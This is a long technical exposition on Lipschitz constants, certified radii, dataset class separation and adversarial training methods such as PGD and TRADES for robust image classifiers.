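# Lipschitz constants and the capacity cost of smoothness in robust networks

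## What a Lipschitz constant says about robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. If the constant is 3, an input change of size 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. For a neural network, the constant measures how sensitive the network is to disturbances of its input.

An image classifier takes a picture as a list $x$ of brightness values, one per pixel and colour channel, and returns a list $F(x)$ of scores, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a change too slight for a person to notice can switch a deep network's prediction, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples. They searched for the smallest change that would move a correctly classified image into another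 class, and found one for every image they tried. For one small network that read handwritten digits with under 2% error, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half the predictions right, because random noise almost never points in the directions in which small changes cause errors.

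Any claim about "small" changes needs a measure of size. Let $\delta$ be the perturbation that an attacker adds to the image. Its $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and its $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, which lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 numbers by about 3% of the full range. An $\ell_2$ limit instead caps the overall length of the perturbation, which the attacker may spread thinly or concentrate on a few pixels. The two norms can differ greatly for the same perturbation. For example, changing every number by the full 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74.

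### Adversarial training

The most direct response is to train on the attacks themselves. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make a loss $\ell$ small, the loss being a number that grows as the scores favour a wrong class. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst perturbation within a distance $\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

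$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the true class and the expectation runs over the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem. They approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the limit, computes how the loss responds to each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back if it has strayed outside the limit, and repeats. The outer minimisation then updates the weights using the perturbed image. With seven such steps per image and a limit of 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean (unperturbed) test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design reaches 95.2% on clean images when it trains on clean images alone.

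If the inner maximisation were exact, a small enough adversarial loss would guarantee that no permitted perturbation fools the network on those images. But PGD may stop short of the worst perturbation, and training then minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that the shortfall is modest. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. Much worse perturbations are therefore probably hard to find by following gradients, though they may still exist.

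### The global and the local constant

A Lipschitz constant limits the effect of every perturbation at once, including those that no attack has tried. For the score function $F$ it is

$$L = \sup_{x \ne x'} \frac{\|F(x)-F(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|},$$

the supremum running over all pairs of inputs. The norms above and below the line need not be the same, and the value of $L$ depends on both, so a constant means little until someone states them. Here both are $\ell_2$ unless the text gives others. Because the pairs range over the whole input space, $L$ is also known as the global Lipschitz constant. The local Lipschitz constant $L(x,\varepsilon)$ is the same ratio with one point fixed at a given input $x$ and the other anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. It can never exceed the global constant and is often far smaller.

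Both quantities are closely related to derivatives. For a differentiable function with a single output, the global constant equals the largest gradient norm, a textbook result that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) restate in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. For a classifier with many scores, the gradient becomes the Jacobian, the matrix whose entries are the rates at which each score responds to each pixel. Its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small input change. The global constant is at most the largest Jacobian norm because each short step along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$ changes the output by at most that norm times the length of the step. It is also at least that large, because a small enough step from the steepest point, taken in the worst direction, changes the output by a factor as close to that norm as one likes. The straight-line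 argument also shows that the largest Jacobian norm within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ is an upper bound on $L(x,\varepsilon)$.

Most networks for images use the ReLU activation, $\max(0,z)$, which has no derivative at its kink at zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, proved that the equality still holds if one uses the limits of the surrounding Jacobians, and the averages of those limits, at each kink. (Their local constant lets both points vary over a region, so it is at least as large as the one with $x$ fixed.) This treatment of kinks matters because software can compute the wrong slope there. For example, $2z - \max(0,z) + \max(0,-z)$ equals $z$, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the PyTorch library computes a slope of 2 at zero. Jordan and Dimakis also proved that such errors occur in only a vanishing fraction of possible ReLU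 networks.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Suppose that $L$ is a known upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $F$. Let $c$ be the predicted class at $x$, and let the margin $M$ be its score minus the highest score of any other class. The attacker adds $\delta$. Call $a$ the resulting change in the score of $c$, and $b$ the change in the score of some rival class. Both are entries of the vector $F(x+\delta)-F(x)$, whose length is at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, so

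$$a^2 + b^2 \le L^2\|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

The rival can draw level only if $b-a \ge M$. Given the limit on $a^2+b^2$, the difference $b-a$ is largest when the two changes are equal and opposite, with the winner falling by $L\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt2$ and the rival rising by as much. That makes $b-a$ at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$, and the prediction cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

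The right-hand side is a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably stays the same. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. If a classifier has a margin of 1.5 at some image and a bound of $L=3$, the certified radius is $1.5/(3\times1.414)$, or about 0.35. At that distance, the winning score could have dropped by 0.75 and the runner-up could have gained 0.75, which would reduce the margin to zero. The factor $\sqrt2$ comes from the $\ell_2$ norm. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm for both inputs and outputs, every score can move by the full $L\|\delta\|_\infty$ and the factor becomes 2.

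Multiplying all the scores by ten preserves the ranking of the classes, so every prediction stays the same on every image, perturbed or not. The margin becomes 15 and the constant becomes 30, so the radius is still 0.35. A small $L$ alone therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, since dividing the scores by a million makes $L$ a million times smaller for any network but leaves its adversarial examples unchanged. A large margin is also not enough without a bound on $L$. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at the image and loses all of it within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose construction keeps $L$ at or below 1, has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

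The derivation used only changes measured from $x$, so the local constant can replace the global one. The certificate then holds up to the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and $M/(\sqrt2\,L(x,\varepsilon))$, since the local constant doesn't bound changes beyond distance $\varepsilon$. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a sharper version that bounds the slope of the difference between two scores directly and then picks the neighbourhood that yields the largest radius. They preferred local bounds because an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes steeply only in the zones between classes. The global constant reflects the steepness of those zones even if no image lies near them. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

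### Robust accuracy from above and from below

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within a stated distance. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run attacks and count the images that are still classified correctly. This count can overestimate robust accuracy because an attack may miss an adversarial example. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a fixed test, AutoAttack, and ran it on more than 50 published models. Nearly all scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points.

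Part of the trouble was the scale of the scores. When scores are very large, the standard cross-entropy loss assigns the predicted class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient had vanished for almost every pixel, and dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. The division doesn't affect the true robust accuracy because it doesn't change any of the model's decisions.

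AutoAttack is now the standard test of robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulates its results for 98 CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard RobustBench, with perturbations limited to 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28%, and its accuracy on clean images is 93.6%, about six points below that of the best ordinary classifier. The robust accuracies are still upper estimates, though a stronger attack would probably lower them less than AutoAttack lowered the estimates from earlier attacks.

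Certified robust accuracy counts only the test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated distance. It can underestimate the true robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate may still be safe at that distance. According to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), certificates can be loose for two reasons. A tight bound on $L$ is hard to obtain, and even the exact constant describes the worst case, while the scores near a particular image may change more slowly.

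Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the gap on a small network for 28-by-28-pixel images. After ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, while the attack DeepFool needed a median perturbation of 0.97 to change the prediction. Most of this eighty-fold gap came from the computed bound on $L$, which was about 40 times larger than the steepest slope they could find. The difference between the global and local constants added a factor of only 1.13, and the remaining factor of 1.82 lay between the local certificate and the attack. This split is approximate, because a search for the steepest slope can miss it. They then trained with the certificate by adding $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the score of every incorrect class, so that the correct class had to lead by enough to certify a radius of $c$. The median certified radius rose to 1.02, beyond the distance at which DeepFool had fooled the ordinary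 network, and the gap between certificate and attack shrank to a factor of 1.72. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the same guarantee covers a change of only 0.036 per pixel, far less than the 0.1 that another method had certified for most images with the same network.

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy only if the value used for $L$ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A common routine for estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite a case in which one method's reference code certified 98.42% of a digit test set, but attacks found adversarial examples for more images than the certificates allowed.

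### Four questions

Low certified accuracy can have several causes. Images of different classes may lie so close together that no smooth function separates them. A smooth classifier may exist, but a network of the given size and activation may be unable to represent it. The network may be able to represent it, but training may not find it. Finally, the trained network may be smooth, but the available bound on $L$ may be too loose to prove it. Ruling out one cause does not rule out the others. For example, *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) proves that if the examples of two classes lie more than a distance $c$ apart, a function with a Lipschitz constant of $2/c$ classifies them correctly under every perturbation shorter than $c/2$. The same paper reports that networks trained for a small constant underfit badly, and that extra capacity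 and longer training hardly improved their certificates.

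## Are real image classes far enough apart for a smooth classifier?

Suppose a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog differ by less than $2\varepsilon$. An attacker who can change each picture by up to $\varepsilon$ can then turn both into the picture halfway between them. A classifier gives that picture a single label, so under attack it must get at least one of the two originals wrong. Whether a smooth and accurate classifier exists therefore depends on how far apart the images of different classes are.

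A set of labelled images is $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested for this property in MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed digits), CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet (a nine-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection). For every image, they searched the training set for the closest image with a different label, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm and pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives the smallest distance for each dataset. The last column gives the same measurement after the labels were randomly reassigned.

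| Dataset | Usual attack radius $\varepsilon$ | Training to training | Test to training | Training to training, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every distance exceeds $2\varepsilon$. SVHN comes closest to this limit, with a distance of 0.094 and a $2\varepsilon$ of 0.062. The CIFAR-10 distance is nearly seven times the attack radius $\varepsilon$.

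The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet rows hold only after some cleaning. The SVHN training set contains one picture twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and a pair of very similar noisy images, one clearly mislabelled. Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 images. In Restricted ImageNet they set aside three pictures that appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two noisy images. With the duplicates left in, the smallest distance between classes is zero in both sets. But each conflicting pair forces only one error, so a few of them barely lower the best possible accuracy.

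Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, extended the measurements to other norms and datasets. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest two with different labels were 3.61 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm. A common $\ell_2$ attack radius for that dataset is 36/255, or 0.14, so the distance is about 13 times twice the radius. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, the smallest distances were 5.24 in $\ell_2$ and 0.27 in $\ell_\infty$. On German traffic signs, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance was only 0.07, barely more than twice 8/255. Neither group measured the full ImageNet set with its thousand classes.

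### From separation to a smooth classifier

Yang and colleagues proved that $r$-separation is enough for a robust and accurate classifier to exist. Let $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ be the set of all images of class $i$, and let $\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^{(i)})$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest of them. Define one score per class,

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}),$$

and predict the class with the lowest score.

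The triangle inequality limits the slope of each score. The distance from $x$ to class $i$ is at most the distance from $x$ to $x'$ plus the distance from $x'$ to class $i$. The same holds with $x$ and $x'$ exchanged, so

$$|f_i(x)-f_i(x')| \le \frac{\|x-x'\|}{r}.$$

For an image $x$ of class $y$, the score $f_y(x)$ is 0 because $x$ belongs to the class, and every other score is at least $2r/r = 2$. If an attacker moves $x$ by less than $r$, each score changes by less than 1. The score of the true class therefore stays below 1 and all the others stay above 1, so the prediction does not change.

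For CIFAR-10, a smallest distance of 0.212 gives $r = 0.106$, or about 27/255. A classifier of this kind would label every measured image correctly under perturbations more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. The best trained network on the public leaderboard reaches 75% accuracy at 8/255.

Yang and colleagues state the theorem for the local Lipschitz constant around the data, but the triangle inequality holds for any two points, so each score is $1/r$-Lipschitz over the whole input space. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm on inputs and outputs, the certificate from the previous section divides a margin of 2 by twice the constant $1/r$, so the certified radius is exactly $r$. Using the global constant does not reduce the radius here because the scores change gradually across the whole gap between classes. The two-class result at the end of the previous section is a special case, and *Rethinking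 Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) uses the same nearest-neighbour distances to prove the result for inputs made of zeros and ones.

A small global constant does not limit accuracy even when classes touch. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that some 1-Lipschitz function has the same decision boundary as the most accurate classifier. When classes touch, though, the margin and the certified radius shrink to zero near the boundary. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) raises the related objection that functions that are accurate and robust around individual points may not necessarily combine into one function that is continuous everywhere. The class-distance scores are continuous over the whole space, so they avoid this problem, but only if the full classes are separated and not just the sampled images.

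### What a finite sample leaves open

No dataset contains every image that could occur in each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that any close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. But adding images can lower the smallest distance between classes and never raise it, and larger samples did give smaller distances. For CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues found 0.27 with 10,000 images, and Yang and colleagues found 0.212 with 50,000. For MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.88 with 10,000 images and 0.737 with 60,000.

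The random labels are a more serious problem for the argument. Even with them, the closest differently labelled CIFAR-10 images were 0.125 apart, twice the distance the halfway attack can bridge at 8/255. The class-distance scores would therefore fit all 50,000 random labels and keep every prediction unchanged under attack, yet do no better than chance on new images. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the true labels raise the smallest distance from 0.125 to 0.212, which shows that the very closest pairs of images share a class. But the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image is almost the same with random labels (0.476) as with true ones (0.479). Most of the separation in CIFAR-10 therefore reflects how far apart any two photographs are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, whatever they depict.

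In practice a classifier would have to measure distances to the training images, and a new cat image may be far from every training image of a dog but even farther from every training image of a cat. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes this point about $r$-separation, which does not constrain distances within a class, and reports distances between and within classes alongside the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier.

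Yang and colleagues also checked whether ordinary network designs can represent a robust function on these images. They trained networks on the test images as well, which they call an unfair advantage. The CIFAR-10 network then classified 100% of the test images correctly, and 99.99% under attack at a radius of 8/255. The corresponding accuracies were 100% and 99.90% for SVHN, and 99.99% and 99.98% for MNIST at a radius of 0.1. The robust accuracies are upper estimates because they were measured with an attack, but they suggest that network size is unlikely to explain low robust accuracy on these particular images. They don't show that the same networks could be robust on images they have never seen. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that ReLU networks may need a size exponential in the input dimension to achieve this, even for well-separated classes.

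### Pixel distance and meaning

A classifier should keep its answer constant within a fixed pixel distance only if the content of the picture stays the same within that distance. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows two altered versions of an ImageNet photograph at the same $\ell_2$ distance from the original. One alteration is invisible, while the other changes what the picture shows. This can happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small $\ell_2$ change. The paper also cites an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain ("shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class), whereas a random perturbation of that size is meaningless to a viewer.

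That perturbation, 0.063 per pixel, is smaller than the $r$ of 0.09 that the measurements on Restricted ImageNet imply, so a class-distance classifier built for that radius would still answer "cat". This counts as a success under the usual definition of robust accuracy, which assumes that the label never changes within the permitted distance. Separation in pixel space therefore allows a constant answer within a given radius but does not make that answer correct. The problem is milder at commonly used radii, such as the 0.005 that Yang and colleagues used for Restricted ImageNet.

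*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves that, as images grow larger, the distance from an image to the nearest one outside its class becomes vanishingly small compared with the typical distance between two images. This seems to contradict the measurements, but the proof covers every possible arrangement of pixel values, almost all of which look like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, so a classifier may be stable on them even if it is fragile on static.

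### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy, and some researchers have argued that the loss is unavoidable. The best-known argument, made by Dimitris Tsipras and co-workers and summarised by Yang and colleagues, uses a constructed classification problem. Each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$. The first feature matches the label except with a small probability, say 5%. Every other feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other.

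The average of many weak features predicts the label almost perfectly, even though each one alone predicts it poorly. With $\eta = 0.1$, a standard deviation of 1 and 3,000 features, the average has a standard deviation of 0.018, so its mean lies 5.5 standard deviations from zero and its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker who is allowed to shift each feature by 0.2 can give the weak features of a positive example the same distribution as those of a negative one. A classifier that relies on the average is therefore nearly perfect on clean data and nearly always wrong under attack. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time in both cases. No classifier can be both nearly perfect on clean data and robust to this attack.

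Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, worked out the exact optimum for a similar case. Two classes follow bell curves with unit variance in every direction and means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where all entries of $\mu$ are positive, and the attacker may change each feature by at most $\beta$. The lowest error that any classifier can achieve under attack is

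$$Q\Big(\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(\mu_i-\beta,\,0)^2}\Big),$$

where $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds $z$. Any feature with a mean below $\beta$ drops out of the sum. It still helps on clean data, so the best classifier for clean data and the best one under attack differ.

Yang and colleagues reply that these bell curves extend without limit, so the two classes overlap and are not $r$-separated, and that the result of Tsipras and co-workers holds only for perturbations of at least $2\eta$. Since they found real images to be separated by much more than the usual radii, they conclude that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification. They are right about the construction, but measuring the distances between its samples, as they did for real images, would not have detected the overlap. In a sample of 25,000 examples per class from the bell curves above,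 the closest pair with different labels is almost 4 apart in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while the attack radius is 0.2. The class-distance scores are perfectly robust on this sample, but no classifier can exceed 95% accuracy on fresh examples under attack.

Human vision is a better reason to believe that robust and accurate classifiers of photographs exist. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, point out that people supply the labels that count as correct and that small perturbations typically don't change their answers. Unlike distance measurements on a fixed dataset, this argument covers unseen pictures, but it applies only to perturbations that leave the content recognisable.

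Bhagoji and colleagues also used the halfway attack to derive a lower bound on the error of every possible classifier. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and linked any two images from different classes that were within $2\beta$ of each other. They then looked for the largest set of linked pairs in which no image appears twice. Under attack, a classifier must get at least one image in each of these pairs wrong, so $m$ pairs among $k$ images per class force an error rate of at least $m/(2k)$. They proved that some classifier attains this rate exactly. This matching is a form of optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

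In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the two classes were so far apart that the bound was nearly uninformative. In $\ell_2$, adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound on all three datasets tested, and the gap was largest on CIFAR-10. Training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging at a radius of 1.5. At that radius, an attack can move two images to a shared midpoint only if they are within 3.0 of each other. Risse and colleagues measured a separation of 3.61, so the lowest possible error on such images should be at or near zero, and overlap between the sampled classes can't explain the failure to converge.

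Later work refined the method. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, derived bounds from the shape of the class distributions. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the linked pairs to groups of images from several classes, though the exact calculation can become too large to run. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), the theoretical minimum error on MNIST and CIFAR-10 remains below the error of the best defences. But a bound computed from a sample is on average too low for the population, because the best classifier for the sample can fit chance features of that sample. A bound of zero therefore shows that the sampled images do not overlap, but the classes may still overlap elsewhere.

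### How much data does a robust classifier need?

Even if a robust classifier exists, the training data may not contain enough information to find it. Prach and Lampert proved this with a construction that works for any training set size. For 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, each input has 23 features. The first 22 are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, which gives about 4.2 million combinations, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number.

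A classifier that reads the sign of the last feature is easy to learn and always right on clean data. But an attacker can set that feature to zero with a tiny perturbation, and a classifier must then know the rule that assigns labels to combinations of the other features. The 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of these combinations, so a classifier has to guess the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method has a robust accuracy below 51%. Yet two inputs with different labels always differ by 2 in at least one feature, so the classes are $r$-separated with $r = 1$, and a classifier that knows the rule is perfectly robust to any perturbation smaller than 1.

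They also proved that if a robust classifier exists and the inputs are bounded, a nearest-neighbour classifier with enough data reaches 99% robust accuracy at half the original radius. But the number of examples used in the proof grows exponentially with the dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, and a radius of 8/255, that number has more than 4,600 digits.

Real images are a less extreme case than either result describes, and Prach and Lampert tested how the amount of training data affects accuracy on them. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on parts of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller sets to keep the computation equal, and measured certified robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points. MNIST and CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, except that accuracy levels off near chance and near 100%.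 More computation on the same data helped much less.

They then looked for a counterpart of the tiny, informative feature in real images. Principal components are perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. In CIFAR-10, the directions after the 512th contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network given only these directions still classified 85% of test images correctly. Perturbations can easily swamp such faint signals. The first 16 directions contain 72% of the variance and are hard to disturb, but networks that rely on them generalise badly. A 1-Lipschitz network that used only these 16 reached 64% certified accuracy on training images and 31% on test images. Using both groups together gave 86% ordinary test accuracy and 35% certified accuracy, compared with 94% and 62% with all directions. So CIFAR-10 does contain predictive directions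 that a robust classifier cannot use, and the classifier has to learn from the rest.

Two further experiments make it less likely that the networks themselves cause the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. A 1-Lipschitz network trained without data augmentation for 3,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 training set fitted that set with almost perfect certified accuracy, even at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1, but did far worse on test images. Depending on one setting in its loss, a single 1-Lipschitz architecture reached either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8% clean with 61.7% certified. No value of that setting gave good results on both. Networks trained this way on 50,000 images do face a trade-off, though it may not persist with unlimited data.

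Prach and Lampert estimated that as the training set grows, the distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to its nearest training image shrinks as if the data had about 28 dimensions. Halving the distance would then take $2^{28}$, or about 270 million, times as many images, and reducing it to about 1 in $\ell_2$ norm would take some $10^{31}$. Nearest-neighbour classification therefore cannot practically solve the problem through more data alone. Neural networks do not necessarily need as many images, because they can learn regularities that a comparison with stored images misses.

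Theory suggests that extra separation between classes reduces the amount of data needed. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, studied classes that a flat boundary can separate with room for perturbations of size $r$. For some such data, the expected robust error of any method is at least proportional to $d/n$, with $d$ features and $n$ examples, while the ordinary error falls in proportion to $1/n$. If the classes have additional room $\gamma$ beyond $r$, the robust error is at most proportional to $\Delta^2/(\gamma^2 n)$, where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the data, and this bound does not include $d$. The theorem applies only when the boundary is flat, either directly or after a fixed transformation of the inputs. No one has shown that photographs can be separated this way with such a margin, although the measured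 gaps between image classes look large enough to allow it.

Because collecting more labelled photographs is expensive, researchers now generate images instead. Prach and Lampert found that the gains continue with up to a million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, though they diminish for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size. The largest of the more recent results that Brau and colleagues review comes from adversarial training on 300 million generated CIFAR-10 images, which took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and reached 74% robust accuracy. The trend fitted in the same work levels off at around 90%, and reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Extrapolating that far assumes that training methods stay the same, so the estimate is better evidence of how inefficiently current methods learn robustness from data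 than of how much computation robustness requires.

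## How adversarial training lowers the local Lipschitz constant

Ordinary training minimises the loss only at the training images, and a network can achieve a low loss there even if its scores change steeply with the input. Take a classifier with one input $t$ and two classes, whose scores are $10+1000t$ and 0, and a training example of the first class at $t=0$. The margin there is 10 and the cross-entropy loss is about 0.00005, but lowering the input by slightly more than 0.01 flips the prediction. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves more generally that, for any margin, positive loss and Lipschitz constant, some classifier has a larger margin, a smaller loss and a larger local Lipschitz constant at a single point.

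Adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst point within $\varepsilon$ of each training input. With $\varepsilon = 0.031$, the worst input in the example is $t=-0.031$, where the first score is $-21$ and the loss is about 21. Training can reduce that loss only by lowering the slope or by raising the score everywhere.

The same calculation works exactly for any linear two-class classifier with score $s(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and label $y=\pm1$. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ limit does the most damage by moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. The signed score $y\,s(x)$ then falls by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the adversarial loss is

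$$\log\!\Big(1+e^{-(y\,s(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\Big).$$

The quantity $\|w\|_1$ is also the Lipschitz constant of $s$ for $\ell_\infty$ changes to the input, so adversarial training here subtracts $\varepsilon$ times that constant from the lead of the correct class. If a classifier puts weights of size 0.01 on all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, an attack at 8/255 lowers the lead by 0.96. With weights of that size on only 100 of the numbers, the attack lowers it by 0.03.

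The formula also shows that once every training example has a margin above $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further, though it also doubles the Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training therefore lowers the constant relative to the margin, but the constant itself may grow. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that an estimated upper bound on the global constant of deep networks rose during adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) argues that the constant matters only because it affects how the loss distributes penalties over the training data.

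The scores of a deep network are not linear in the input, but a low worst-case loss still limits how much the outputs can vary. If the loss is at most 0.1 everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of an image, the probability of the true class is at least $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905, throughout that region. The absolute changes in the class probabilities between any two points there then add up to at most 0.19. In an ordinary network, an attack can move nearly all the probability from one class to another, a total change of almost 2. Mądry and colleagues found that the highest losses PGD reached around an image were much lower after adversarial training.

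This argument limits the total change across the neighbourhood. A ripple in the probabilities less than 0.19 high would stay within that limit but could still have a steep slope. The raw scores can vary even more, because the loss is almost the same for a lead of 10 as for a lead of 20. Whether the local constant falls therefore has to be measured.

### TRADES

A training method can also penalise the change in the output directly. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack, called the robust error, into the sum of two parts. The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong even without a perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted perturbation to change the answer.

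Their example of the conflict between natural and robust error is a line divided into intervals of length $\varepsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that follows the intervals has no natural error but a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has a natural and robust error of 50%. Neighbouring intervals touch, so the example lacks the separation that Yang and colleagues measured between classes of photographs, but it shows why a designer might want to weight the two errors separately.

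Their method, TRADES, does this with the objective

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ gives the class probabilities and $\beta$ is the weight on smoothness (Zhang and colleagues write it as $1/\lambda$). The first term is the ordinary loss. The second compares the output at the perturbed image with the output at the clean one. Later papers, including *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, write it as a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they agree.

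With two classes, the classifier has a single score whose sign decides the class, and the second term applies a loss to the product of the clean and perturbed scores. If a perturbation flips the prediction, the scores have opposite signs and their product is negative. The usual losses are at least 1 for negative numbers, so every image that counts towards the boundary error has a penalty of at least 1. The average penalty is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error.

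TRADES finds the worst perturbation with the same projected gradient steps as adversarial training, but it has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image. At the clean image, the difference in output is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero. The second term doesn't use the label $y$, so unlabelled images can also be used for smoothing.

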